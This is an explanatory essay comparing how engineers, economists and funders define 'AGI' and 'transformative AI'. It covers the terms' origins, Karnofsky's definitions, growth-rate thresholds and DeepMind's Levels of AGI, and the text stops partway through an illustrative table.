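# What "AGI" and "transformative AI" mean to engineers, economists and lawmakers, and whether their forecasts can be compared

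## Two loose terms, and the ideas needed to judge them

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI with abilities about as broad as a human's. Transformative AI means AI that causes a change comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Most forecasts of advanced AI give a date for one or the other. Laboratories, economists, companies and lawmakers all use at least one of these terms, but they set different thresholds, count different tasks, and would accept different evidence that a system had met the threshold.

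Suppose an engineer expects AGI in 2028 and an economist expects it in 2055. The engineer means a system that can do nearly any task a skilled person does at a computer. The economist means AI that has taken over most paid work, including work on building sites and hospital wards. If they swapped definitions, the economist might well say 2028 and the engineer 2055, since factories need time to build robots and hospitals need time to change. So although their dates are 27 years apart, they may not disagree about when any particular event will happen. Conversely, two people can both say 2035 and expect quite different futures.

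For *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, a September 2026 article in *Scientific American*, Musser talked to several researchers about what the term means. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, holds that AGI arrived with the early large language models, which learn by predicting the next word of a text, because they could already do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Joscha Bach, who worked on AGI long before it was fashionable, thinks a truly intelligent system would learn far more from far less text than today's models need. Each could accept every fact the other cites about the models and still give a different date for AGI.

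### Where the words came from

The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 paper for a conference on molecular nanotechnology. Gubrud worried that self-replicating factories and advanced AI would set off an arms race. The paper defines "advanced artificial general intelligence" as AI that rivals or surpasses the human brain in complexity and speed, can reason with general knowledge, and is usable in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human mind. It need not be conscious, because Gubrud's concern was whether it could replace people in running a mine, piloting an airplane or planning a battle. People get tired, make mistakes and resist senseless wars, and Gubrud thought this had slowed weapons development in the Cold War.

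The phrase caught on independently of Gubrud's paper. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?* (2011), Goertzel recalls that around 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond, and needed a title. "Real AI" seemed too controversial. Goertzel emailed friends for ideas, and Shane Legg, an AI researcher who had once worked for him and later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "artificial general intelligence". The book came out in 2005. Goertzel heard about Gubrud's paper only after he had begun to spread the term.

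He didn't love the term "AGI". No real system will ever be totally general, he points out, and "intelligence" is hardly better, since Legg and a colleague had collected more than 70 definitions of it. But the main rival, "strong AI", implied that existing systems were "weak" and already had a separate meaning in philosophy. So "AGI" entered wide use as the title of a book on several different approaches, and nobody chose it as something to forecast.

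Holden Karnofsky of the funder Open Philanthropy introduced the newer term, "transformative AI", in 2016 as an alternative to "AGI", defined by the size of the historical change AI causes rather than by the machine's abilities.

### Vagueness, ambiguity and contestedness

People who complain that AGI is ill-defined may have any of three defects in mind, and the cures differ.

A term is vague when it has no sharp threshold, as with "tall" or "heap". AGI is vague if it means AI that matches humans at most tasks. "Most" could mean 60 percent or 99, and the humans could be average adults or the best in each field. Goertzel told Musser that the human level is itself "an arbitrary point". Naming a number removes the vagueness, but how much the choice of number affects a forecast depends on the speed of progress. If AI goes from 90 to 99 percent of tasks within a year, choosing between those thresholds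 changes the forecast by at most a year. If the last tasks take three decades, the forecast depends almost entirely on the number chosen.

A word is ambiguous when it has several meanings, as "bank" can mean a lender or the side of a river. Agüera y Arcas complains that many people now say AGI when they mean superintelligence, AI well beyond the human level, or when they are asking whether a machine has a soul or is conscious. Those are separate subjects, and setting a threshold for AGI would not distinguish them. He also separates generality from level of skill, which the term tends to conflate. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. Using a different word for each meaning would remove the ambiguity, though each new word may itself be vague.

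Essential contestedness is harder to remove. The philosopher W. B. Gallie introduced the idea in 1956, and his examples included "democracy" and "work of art". Calling something a work of art credits it with an achievement. That achievement has several ingredients, people weigh them differently, and each side knows that others dispute its use of the word. Gallie thought such disputes could be reasonable and still never end.

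People who argue over whether a model is truly intelligent often disagree about which quality of human thought should count as intelligence. Goertzel says that OpenAI's Astra model lacks a creative spark and does only what he could do on his own, though faster. Bach cares about how little a system needs to read before it can reason well, and Agüera y Arcas about the open-ended range of things one can ask of a model. If a standards committee fixed the definition, those who disagreed with it would reply that the committee had chosen the wrong quality.

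Still, AGI probably isn't contested in Gallie's sense everywhere the term is used. Gallie also required that rival users trace their concept back to one exemplar whose achievement they all acknowledge. For AGI, the obvious candidate is the human mind, but it fits this requirement only loosely. More importantly, a survey can define AGI by a list of tasks. Choosing the tasks involves value judgments, but a respondent doesn't have to share them to estimate when AI will be able to do the tasks.

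### Interpretive flexibility, and how one meaning wins

All three defects concern what a word means, but sociologists have looked at the groups who use it. A term or object has interpretive flexibility when it can mean different things to different groups who all use it. The idea came to the study of technology from the study of science. In *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts*, Pinch and Bijker (1984) adopted a rule from sociologists of scientific knowledge that true and false beliefs should be explained in the same way. A historian who follows this rule can't explain physicists' belief in X-rays by saying that X-rays exist, and then explain the belief in N-rays, a supposed radiation that turned out not to exist, by vanity or wishful thinking. Pinch and Bijker wanted successful and failed machines to be explained in the same way too, and one of their examples was the bicycle.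 On this approach, saying that a design was the best doesn't explain why it won, because the groups involved disagreed about what it was supposed to be good for.

Many different machines coexisted in the late nineteenth century, and *The Social Construction of Mountain Bikes*, a later study that uses the method, says they all had an equal claim to the name "bicycle". The air-filled tire shows how the field narrowed. Dunlop thought it the best remedy for vibration, but few others liked it. It was ugly and hard to engineer, and sport cyclists didn't much mind being shaken. Then it turned out to be fast, and according to *The Social Construction*, a set of university course notes, it won as an answer to the "need for speed" rather than to vibration.

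Pinch and Bijker call this narrowing "closure": the alternatives drop away and one version becomes simply "the" bicycle. With the tire, closure happened because people redefined the problem. Closure can also be rhetorical, when someone announces that the problem is solved, as in advertisements for a bicycle's safety, and enough people accept the claim.

AGI has not reached closure, despite attempts of both kinds. Musser suspects that anyone who draws a precise line now does so because they have "decided enough is enough", which would be pure rhetorical closure. Karnofsky's shift from describing the machine to describing its historical effect looks more like a redefinition of the problem. The comparison with bicycles is limited because no test can show which definition of AGI is right, whereas cyclists could find out on a track that the air tire was faster.

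### Boundary objects

Groups can work together without agreeing on one meaning, though the bicycle story might suggest otherwise. *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects* (Star and Griesemer, 1989) describes how this happened at the Museum of Vertebrate Zoology at Berkeley between 1907 and 1939. Annie Alexander, who founded and paid for the museum, wanted a record of California's vanishing wildlife. Joseph Grinnell, its first director, wanted data for a theory of how changing environments drive evolution. The university's administrators wanted prestige and funding. Amateur collectors enjoyed the expeditions and hoped to help conservation and science. Trappers wanted to be paid, and Alexander complained that it was next to impossible to stop them from hitting the animals on the head, which broke the skulls.

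Star and Griesemer give two reasons why this worked. One is that Grinnell set strict methods for preserving a specimen, labeling it, and recording its habitat and time of capture in a standard notebook. Collectors could follow these methods without knowing any evolutionary theory or agreeing on why they were doing the work.

The other reason was what Star and Griesemer call boundary objects, which groups share while they work together without agreeing on what the objects mean. Such objects are "weakly structured in common use, and become strongly structured in individual-site use". California was one. The collectors' maps of the state looked like ordinary road maps, with campsites, trails and good places to collect. The biologists' maps had the same outline but were shaded to show "life zones", an abstract ecological concept. The shared outline let each group use its own map while still talking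 about the same place.

Star and Griesemer distinguish four kinds of boundary object. Objects with *coincident boundaries* have the same edges but different contents for different groups, as California did. *Repositories* are indexed collections from which each group takes what it needs, such as the museum or a library. *Standardized forms* are forms such as those the collectors filled in for each animal. An *ideal type*, such as a species, is a description that fits no single specimen exactly. Star and Griesemer say that it adapts to local uses because it is "fairly vague". AGI most resembles an ideal type, and if its looseness is ever an advantage, this adaptability is probably the reason.

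The museum is weak evidence for that, though. It is a single, successful case, and Star and Griesemer acknowledge that they tell the stories of the director and the patron far more fully than those of the collectors. The trappers took part for money and needed no shared idea of California. The loose objects also always came with strict rules about labels and notebooks. So if an economist and an engineer both talk about AGI and manage to cooperate, it doesn't follow that the word helped them do so.

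Star (2010), in *This is Not a Boundary Object*, complains that much of the later work using the concept concentrates on interpretive flexibility and neglects the rest. By that standard, almost anything would qualify as a boundary object, since almost anything can mean different things to different people. One of Star's examples is the American flag. Stoytcheva explains in *The American flag in context* that Star finds it more interesting to study the networks of people whose work intersects through the flag than to say that people interpret it differently.

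Star requires shared work arrangements as well as differing interpretations. *The Boundaries of Boundary Objects*, another page of Stoytcheva's online guide, describes groups that have different interests but share an "information and work requirement", which gives the object its form. Star also requires movement back and forth between the loose common version and the precise local ones. A biologist at the museum could turn a collector's specimen and notes into a point on a map of life zones, then ask the collectors for more animals from a part of California where the map was blank. A word that people use only loosely fails this condition, and so does a technical definition used only by the group that wrote it.

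The movement doesn't always last. Samuel Moore quotes Star's remark that, over time, administrators and regulators often try to control the movement and make the loose and precise versions equivalent. A statute or contract that fixes one definition of AGI for everyone it covers is such an attempt.

### Incommensurability

Even if each group has its own precise version of a term, it may be impossible to convert a claim from one version into another. The strongest word for this is "incommensurable", which comes from Greek geometry. The side and diagonal of a square are incommensurable because no unit of length, however small, fits a whole number of times into both. The ratio between them is √2, which can't be written as a fraction of whole numbers. Thomas Kuhn and Paul Feyerabend both applied the word to scientific theories in 1962.

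Kuhn used "incommensurability" for several things at once. One was a difference in meaning. After Copernicus, astronomers changed what they meant by "planet", so the Earth became one and the Sun and the Moon stopped being planets. Another was a difference in standards, or which problems a theory has to solve. Some of Newton's critics thought that a theory of gravity without a mechanism had failed at its main task, while his followers came to accept the theory without one. Kuhn also held that no neutral measure, acceptable to both sides, could settle the choice between the theories. Feyerabend used the term more narrowly, for differences in meaning. His example was the medieval notion of impetus, an inner force that keeps a thrown stone moving. Nobody can define impetus inside Newton's mechanics, because the principles that give it sense contradict Newton's. He expected such cases only between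 comprehensive theories, not between any two people who use a word differently.

Forecasts of AI can differ in meaning, differ in standards, or lack a common measure, and it helps to keep these apart. A difference in meaning can be harmless. Celsius and Fahrenheit define a degree differently, but F = 9C/5 + 32 converts one into the other exactly. Similarly, two laboratories with different task lists could publish both lists and score every system on each. People can also agree on a meaning but apply different standards. Two people might agree that the milestone is "does a software engineer's job as well as a human", but if one would accept a test score and the other would want to see a year of actual employment, they would announce it in different years. Their forecasts would lack a common measure only if they agreed on the facts, stated their tests, and there was still no rule for getting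 from one claim to the other. Showing that meanings or standards differ is not enough to establish this much stronger claim, which needs a separate argument.

Kuhn later insisted that incommensurable doesn't mean incomparable. The diagonal of a square is longer than its side, and anyone can approximate the ratio as closely as they like. The philosopher Donald Davidson went further in 1974, objecting that anyone who can explain in plain English how two conceptual schemes differ has already gone a long way toward translating them. Dates are easier to compare than theories in at least one respect, because everybody uses the same calendar. The engineer and the economist may not know how long AI takes to get from the computer to the building site, which they would need to know to convert one forecast into the other, but evidence can reduce that ignorance.

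### Four questions

These ideas give four questions to put to any use of "AGI" or "transformative AI", whether in a contract, a statute or a survey.

1. Who shares the term? A definition that only one laboratory uses may be admirably precise, but it can't connect that laboratory to anyone else.
2. What joint work does the term support? Using the same word at a conference is not enough. There should be something people do together, such as dividing up money or collecting data, that would go worse without the word.
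3. What is each group's precise version? Some groups will turn out to have only the loose one.
4. Can one version be translated into another? The answer may be an exact rule, or only an ordering (this milestone can't come before that one), or a conversion that depends on facts nobody knows yet.

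## Open Philanthropy's transformative AI: a definition by historical impact

In May 2016 Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving, was about to make the risks of advanced AI one of its main priorities. Its staff judged causes partly by importance, meaning how many people a problem affects and how deeply. They also believed in "hits-based giving", which accepts many failed grants for the chance of one enormous success, so they liked to ask how large an effect could conceivably be. In US policy, the most extreme scenarios they had discussed were worth hundreds of billions of dollars a year. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, suggested a higher standard, the most significant developments in history. He expected almost every cause to fall short of it, but thought AI might meet it.

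A term based on resemblance to humans is of little use to a funder with this question. Karnofsky set aside whether machines might be conscious or have emotions, because the answer wouldn't tell him how much AI would change the world. He also thought AI could change the world without many human abilities. A system that read the scientific literature, proposed hypotheses and designed experiments might speed up technology as much as the industrial revolution did, even if it couldn't cook a meal or run a meeting. A funder watching only for AGI would miss such a system. He therefore meant "transformative AI" to be, for the most part, a less restrictive term than AGI, superintelligence or "high-level machine intelligence". The last of these then meant AI that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person.

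### A capability test inside an impact concept

Karnofsky gave two definitions. Definition 1 is the comparison with the agricultural and industrial revolutions: AI counts if it brings about a transition on that scale or a larger one. He knew that this left a lot to judgment, so Definition 2 counts AI as transformative if it fits at least one of three descriptions:

- **Science.** AI could perform every necessary function of human scientists, without their help, in developing some other technology, and people eventually credit that technology as the main driver of a transition on this scale.
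- **Work.** AI could do the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs worldwide, or over 50 percent of world wages, or both. It must do them unaided and at roughly the cost of employing humans.
- **AI-centered technology.** Surveillance, autonomous weapons or something similar becomes advanced enough to be the main driver of such a transition itself.

Nobody could check the science description on the day a laboratory finished the system, because it depends on what people later say about an invention that doesn't exist yet. The work description is a capability definition, meaning that it depends on what a system can do, whether or not anyone uses it. One could in principle test it straight away with a list of 2016 occupations, their wages and the price of running the AI, and a system could meet it before anyone lost a job. Karnofsky included it as a proxy for impact, because he thought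 AI this capable would probably be enough for a major economic transformation and would probably be far better than humans in some fields.

The fixed date matters because if the list of tasks were updated every year, people would keep moving to whatever AI couldn't do, and AI might never reach half. People moved to other work in the same way when machines took over most of the farm work that occupied them in 1800. Karnofsky's "and/or" also matters because it lets AI qualify by either jobs or wages. Office work in rich countries makes up a larger share of the world's wages than of its jobs, so AI confined to computers could pass the wage test well before the jobs test.

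He also wrote that neither definition "strictly implies the other", though he thought AI that met Definition 2 would quite likely meet Definition 1. AI could meet Definition 2 without causing a transition if licensing laws and distrust kept people in their jobs long after it was able to do half the world's paid work. Conversely, human scientists might use AI to invent very cheap fusion power, which then transforms the world, although the AI could never have done the research alone. That AI would meet Definition 1 by helping to bring about a transition, but it wouldn't fit any of the three descriptions in Definition 2.

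Karnofsky put the probability of transformative AI within 20 years, by 2036, at 10 percent or more, and called this view "moderately robust". He was highly confident that a thorough investigation would give at least 1 percent. For predictions where detail mattered, he used Definition 2, so his forecast could come true because of a capability that had not yet changed much.

Karnofsky admitted that the evidence for his estimate was thin. Much of it came from long conversations with three technical advisors, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, who were friends of his and not a representative sample. He also cited a survey by Müller and Bostrom in which highly cited AI researchers gave the year by which they saw a 10 percent chance of high-level machine intelligence. The median answer was 2024 and the mean 2034. Since he considered that milestone mostly stricter than his own, he took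 the survey as some support for a probability of at least 10 percent by 2036. The inference is reasonable if AI that can do the work of most professions would also count as transformative, but it gives only a lower bound. Karnofsky also suspected that the researchers had answered without much thought.

### Readers who heard "fourth industrial revolution"

Three years later, Karnofsky's colleague Muehlhauser (2019), in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, reported that most people who came across the definition without already knowing the funder's work misunderstood it. He thought this was understandable because many people were saying that AI would bring a "fourth industrial revolution", and they usually meant something much smaller than Open Philanthropy did.

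To correct this, Muehlhauser charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. The change after the original industrial revolution is much larger than anything around the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars. It also dwarfs the "second and third industrial revolutions", the ones that a fourth would follow. (The agricultural revolution is missing because most of it happened before recorded history.)

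Muehlhauser's evidence of misunderstanding was the staff's own experience, not a survey, but the problem he described is plausible. The chart shows the rough size of the change but gives no threshold for how far the measures would have to move for AI to count as transformative. He also clarified that Open Philanthropy saw a decent chance that a change on this scale would be more or less locked in by 2036, but did not necessarily expect it to have happened by then. An ordinary economy in 2036 would therefore not refute the forecast.

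### Grades of transformation

Muehlhauser wanted readers to use "transformative" for one very large change. In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) also noticed that people used the word loosely. Deloitte had written that AI "is transforming" finance, and the White House that it was transforming American life. Even scholars who used the exact phrase "transformative AI" disagreed about its meaning. Horowitz had defined it as AI that goes beyond a narrow task but "falls short of achieving superintelligence", which excludes the systems that would probably have the largest effects. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone responded by distinguishing degrees of transformation instead of reserving the word for one.

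Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone require every grade of transformative AI to involve "practically irreversible" change, which no group could undo even with the will, knowledge and resources to try. They add breadth, or how many parts of life change, and extremity, or how much they change, because irreversibility alone can't be enough when even the QWERTY keyboard is one of their examples of a technology society is stuck with. *Narrowly transformative AI* could irreversibly change one domain, as nuclear weapons changed war. Plain *transformative AI* could change most important aspects of life, as electricity did. *Radically transformative AI* could also cause radical changes in the measures of human progress and well-being, as the agricultural and industrial revolutions did.

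Karnofsky's "transformative" AI is therefore "radically transformative" here, and "transformative" alone now means an impact comparable to electricity's. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone thought this milder concept would let more scholars join the discussion, since many people believed the radical kind was centuries away or impossible. It probably would, but two people who both predict "transformative AI by 2035" may now be predicting changes of very different sizes.

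They also point out that historians don't agree that any single technology, even the steam engine, brought about the industrial revolution. Clusters of technologies seem to have caused it, perhaps together with other social changes. If so, people might never agree on the "most significant driver" of the next such transition, even with hindsight, which is a problem for Karnofsky's Definition 2.

Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, instead used a numerical threshold. They defined transformative AI as AI that significantly transforms society by replacing humans in 50 percent or more of economically useful work. They noted that the field had not agreed on a threshold, and they left the term out of their questionnaire. They asked people at AI conferences when AI would be able to do 50, 90 and 99 percent of the tasks humans are paid for. For collections of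 specialized systems, the median respondent saw an even chance of reaching 50 percent in 10 years and 99 percent in 50 years, a difference of 40 years depending on the threshold.

### Turning history into a growth rate

Researchers at Open Philanthropy tried to make the comparison with the industrial revolution measurable. Ajeya Cotra, who released a *Draft report on AI timelines* in 2020, explained how she defines transformative AI in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021). She took an impact as large as the industrial revolution's to mean that AI makes economic growth ten times faster than it is now, when the world economy doubles about every 25 years.

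Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, studied nearly the same threshold. He considered whether "explosive growth", meaning growth in gross world product of more than 30 percent a year, could happen by 2100. Growth since 1900 has averaged about 3 percent a year.

The arithmetic is simple. After T years at growth rate g, an economy is (1 + g)^T times its original size. Setting this equal to 2 gives the doubling time:

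T = ln 2 / ln(1 + g)

At 3 percent growth, the doubling time T is 0.693/0.0296, or about 23 years. At 30 percent it is 0.693/0.262, or about 2.6 years. A decade of growth makes the world about a third richer at 3 percent and almost 14 times richer at 30 percent. Multiplying the growth rate by ten shortens the doubling time by slightly less than a factor of ten, since doubling in 2.5 years takes 32 percent growth, but the difference is too small to matter.

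Writing for Open Philanthropy, Davidson defended the possibility of thirty percent growth by pointing out that growth had sped up enormously over the past 10,000 years, though he knew it had been fairly steady recently. For most of that time, a richer world supported more people, who had more ideas, which made the world richer still. This feedback loop ended when people in richer countries began having fewer children. If AI could do the work of people, including research, an economy could again turn extra output into extra workers. Davidson concluded that economics gave no good reason to dismiss transformative AI this century, but this leaves open how likely it is.

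A growth threshold is much easier to check than "comparable to the industrial revolution", but it changes the definition. The industrial revolution never produced 30 percent growth; it led to the 3 percent that people now consider normal. Cotra and Davidson kept the idea of a large acceleration, but one of this size would be felt within a few years rather than over several generations. The threshold also leaves out changes that barely affect output. For example, surveillance that made a dictatorship permanent might count under Karnofsky's Definition 1 while growth stayed at 3 percent.

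Trammell and Korinek's *Economic Growth Under Transformative AI* (2023) starts instead from two patterns in economics textbooks. In industrialized countries, output per person has long grown at a fairly stable rate, and workers have received a fairly stable share of income. AI may be transformative, they write, in the sense that it may break one or both of these patterns. By this definition, a collapse in labor's share of income would be enough to make AI transformative, whatever happened to growth. In the models they review, fully automating production would dramatically raise growth and lower labor's share, whereas automating research might not transform the economy by itself. This gives reason to doubt that automating research alone would satisfy Definition 1.

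### The economists' threshold

Economists have since adopted a lower threshold. *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2025) sets out nine "Grand Challenges" for economists, including growth, income distribution and human well-being. According to a summary by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), the paper defines transformative AI as AI that raises total factor productivity growth by at least 3 to 5 times the historical averages. Total factor productivity is the part of output that the amount of labor and capital can't account for, and it grows when people find better ways to use what they have. Brynjolfsson and his coauthors suggest several ways AI might raise it, such as making cognitive labor abundant or creating new kinds of organization, but they define transformative AI by its impact, however it is achieved.

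If productivity has historically grown by roughly 1 percent a year, the threshold is 3 to 5 percent. In the standard growth model, higher productivity also encourages investment, so output per worker eventually grows faster than productivity. If labor receives 60 percent of income, the long-run growth rate of output per worker is productivity growth divided by 0.6, or about 5 to 8 percent. Output per worker would then double every 9 to 14 years. That growth would be extraordinary for a rich country but far below Davidson's 30 percent. The phrase "at least 3 to 5 times" is also ambiguous, because an economy growing at four times the average would meet the lower figure but not the upper one.

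The same three economists, Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, have also used the term for a capability. For a conference in September 2025, they told contributors to assume that transformative AI already existed and to work out what would follow. According to *Introduction for “The Economics of Transformative AI”*, one description they offered was Amodei's phrase "country of geniuses in a data center", meaning millions of systems at or above the level of the brightest people in virtually every cognitive field, each working 10 to 100 times faster than a human. The assignment was sensible because economists can't study the effects of something they have defined by its effects. But it leaves open whether such systems would raise productivity growth threefold. One contributor, Ben Jones, argued that physical experiments, regulatory approval and slow adoption would hold back innovation even if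 AI intelligence were unlimited.

In 2026 economists used "transformative AI" in at least three ways. The broadest use was in a statement of July 13. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) announced it with more than 200 signatories, including 16 Nobel laureates, and two days later Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) put the number close to 2,000. The statement warns of a possible transformation "larger than the Industrial Revolution" over a much shorter time and urges people to understand "the economics of transformative AI", but it gives no threshold for what counts as transformative.

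*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026), a paper on how to share the gains from AI, uses the term most strictly. It defines transformative AI as AI that lets unaided machines do every economically valuable task better than humans, and so automate all labor "if implemented". The phrase "if implemented" makes this a capability definition, because the AI qualifies whether or not it is deployed. It is far more demanding than Karnofsky's threshold of half of the work done in 2016.

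*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) falls in between. It models three futures up to 2030 without assigning probabilities, and describes AI as having "transformative effects" in the most extreme one. In that scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, growth reaches 15 percent a year, and labor's share of income falls from 60 to 45 percent. In the modest scenario, output in 2030 is only 1.6 percent higher than without AI, which the paper notes is slightly above an estimate by the Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu. Acemoglu's estimate is consistent with his signing the July statement, since one can think a huge change unlikely and still want to prepare for it. But he might not have signed a text that committed him to 30 percent growth, or even to 5 percent.

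### One economy, several verdicts

Suppose AI could do, unaided and at the same cost as human workers, the tasks for which people were paid just over half of the world's wages in 2016. Hospitals, courts and small firms have been slow to adopt it, so people still do most of this work. World output grows by 4 percent a year instead of 3, so it doubles in about 18 years instead of 23. Has transformative AI arrived?

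| Version | Test | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky, Definition 1 | A transition on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution | Not yet |
| Karnofsky, Definition 2 | Any one of three descriptions, including ability to do over half of 2016 work by wages | Yes |
| Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, radical grade | Potential for radical change in measures of human progress | Probably |
| Gruetzemacher and colleagues | Replaces humans in at least half of economically useful work | No |
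| Cotra, on AXRP | Growth ten times faster | No |
| Trammell and Korinek | Breaks stable growth or labor's stable share of income | Depends on labor's share |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Productivity growth at least 3 to 5 times the historical average | Probably not |
| *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* | Ability to do every valuable task better than humans | No |

Some of these verdicts are less certain than they appear. Definition 1 gets "not yet" because people may recognize a transition only long after it has begun, and historians might one day date the start of a new era to this year of 4 percent growth. The survey by Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee gets a "no" because its written definition requires AI to replace people. But its questions were about what AI would be *able* to do, and on that basis the answer is yes. The economists' threshold requires productivity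 growth to at least triple. If the workforce and the capital stock grow as before, the extra percentage point of growth comes entirely from productivity, whose growth only doubles, from 1 percent to 2.

So someone who had forecast transformative AI for that year would be right under Definition 2 and wrong under Cotra's version, even if everyone agreed on what AI could do and how fast the economy was growing.

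The economy could also grow rapidly while AI fails Karnofsky's work test. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, the economy doubles every five years, and AI does almost half of cognitive work but no physical work, so it does less than half of all work. It would fail the test unless it could do a good deal more than firms actually use it for. The economy would also fail Davidson's test, because it would grow at only half the required rate.

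Even the growth tests depend on how well statisticians measure output. Agrawal and colleagues describe a chapter in which Coyle and Poquiz argue that current GDP figures miss much of what AI contributes, such as free digital goods and better personalized services. If that's right, the 4 percent in the example could be an underestimate, and an economy could pass a productivity threshold without the official figures showing it.

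## DeepMind's levels of AGI and other scales of capability

Official growth figures come out months late, too late for a laboratory that wants to know how capable its newly trained model is. "Levels of AGI" (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2024), a Google DeepMind paper, proposes grading AI systems much as engineers grade self-driving cars. The paper first appeared in 2023 and was revised in September 2025. Shane Legg, who had suggested the name "artificial general intelligence" two decades earlier, is one of its eight coauthors.

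### Performance, generality and autonomy

The levels combine performance, which is how well a system does a task compared with people, and generality, which is the range of tasks on which it reaches a given standard. Generality has only two values here, narrow and general. A general system handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including "metacognitive" ones such as learning a new skill.

| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example (2023) |
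|---|---|---|---|
| 0, No AI | No AI involved | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the tasks |
| 1, Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | SHRDLU, an early rule-based program | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| 2, Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| 3, Expert | At least the 90th percentile | The image generator DALL-E 2 | None |
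| 4, Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5, Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures | None |

Levels 2 and above compare a system with adults who have the relevant skill, which for English writing means people literate and fluent in English. A general system's level is the minimum it reaches on *most* tasks, so a Competent AGI may be superhuman at some things. Level 4 was called "Virtuoso" until the 2025 revision, and a general system at Level 5 is an artificial superintelligence.

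The ratings in the last column date from September 2023 and are now out of date. Morris and colleagues judged the best chatbots of the time Competent at short essays and simple coding, but only Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics and getting facts right.

A separate scale measures autonomy. At level 0 a human does everything; at levels 1 to 4 AI serves as a tool, a consultant, a collaborator and an expert; at level 5 it is a fully autonomous agent. Someone who asks a chatbot to summarize documents is using it as a consultant. Greater capability "unlocks" higher levels of autonomy but does not require them, so a laboratory could build an Expert AGI and let people use it only as a consultant. Morris and colleagues keep capability and autonomy on separate scales because risk depends on both. OpenAI's charter, by contrast, includes "highly autonomous" in its definition of AGI.

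### Potential and deployment

Behind the levels are six principles that Morris and colleagues think any definition of AGI should follow:

1. Judge what a system can do, and ignore how it does it. It needn't think like a human or be conscious.
2. Require both generality and performance.
3. Require cognitive and metacognitive tasks, but not physical ones.
4. Require potential, not deployment.
5. Test on realistic tasks that people value, even if these are harder to score.
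6. Describe stages on the way to AGI instead of a single endpoint.

The fourth principle is meant to exclude definitions based on impact. If AI *could* replace most office workers, it counts as AGI, whether or not any employer uses it. On this view, neither Ajeya Cotra's tenfold rise in growth nor the economists' productivity threshold can define AGI. Karnofsky's test of whether AI could do half the paid work of 2016 would satisfy the principle, although he wrote it to define transformative AI.

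Morris and colleagues argue that requiring deployment would bring in non-technical obstacles, such as law and public acceptance, along with ethical and safety concerns. The safety concern seems to me the strongest of these. If a system had to be in wide use before it counted as AGI, the label would come too late to inform the decision to release it. But because the levels don't require deployment, reaching one gives no date for any economic effect. Morris and colleagues say that Competent AGI "may precipitate rapid societal change", but that forecast depends as much on how institutions such as hospitals and courts use AI as on what AI can do.

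A system's potential is also hard to separate from its deployment. "Levels of AGI" rates DALL-E 2 as Expert in theory but suggests that it might be only Competent in practice, because most people couldn't write the prompts that produced its best pictures. The paper asks for benchmarks that approximate deployed performance, so a tester still has to decide which users to assume.

### Translation or relabeling?

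Before giving their own scale, Morris and colleagues review nine definitions of AGI or something close to it. They assign no level on their scale to four of these. They think Turing's test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation, mostly shows how easily people are fooled. John Searle's "strong AI" seems to require consciousness, and there is no agreed way to detect it. Gubrud's 1997 definition asks for a machine that rivals the brain in complexity, which they consider unnecessary. Gary Marcus proposed five tasks, including cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, but Morris and colleagues doubt that passing all five would be enough for AGI.

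"Levels of AGI" does place the other five definitions on its scale. It classifies Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig's claim that the chatbots of 2023 were already AGI as Emerging. It calls Competent "probably the best catch-all" for older definitions, including Legg's (a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically can) and Murray Shanahan's (one that can learn as broad a range of tasks as a human). It classifies OpenAI's threshold of outperforming humans at most economically valuable work as Exceptional.

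These assignments translate the old definitions only if a system would satisfy each definition exactly when it reached the assigned level, and some clearly fail that test. Mustafa Suleyman's test, also assigned to Competent, is to turn $100,000 into $1 million within several months. The median skilled adult can't do that, so a Competent AGI might not be able to either, while a lucky trading program could pass without being general. It is also unclear why OpenAI's threshold needs the 99th percentile, since AI slightly better than the typical worker in most jobs would arguably meet it.

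DeepMind's levels conflict most with the view of Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, who held that generality was enough for AGI. Morris and colleagues also require performance. Calling the 2023 chatbots "Emerging AGI" lets both sides use the word, but it doesn't settle whether generality is enough.

Assigning these definitions to levels is mostly relabeling, but it suggests an order. Any Exceptional AGI is also Competent, so if the assignments were right, OpenAI's milestone couldn't come before Legg's. Someone comparing forecasts of the two would at least know that Legg's date should be earlier.

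### One system, four levels

Even a forecast that specifies a level doesn't settle how many tasks count as "most" or which humans the system is compared with. Suppose the test consists of ten tasks, and a system gets the following invented scores.

| Task | Adults with the skill | Percentile among them | Percentile among all adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a report | 50% | 98 | 99.0 |
| Programming | 5% | 96 | 99.8 |
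| Solving calculus problems | 10% | 95 | 99.5 |
| Translating from Spanish | 10% | 94 | 99.4 |
| Reviewing a contract | 1% | 92 | 99.9 |
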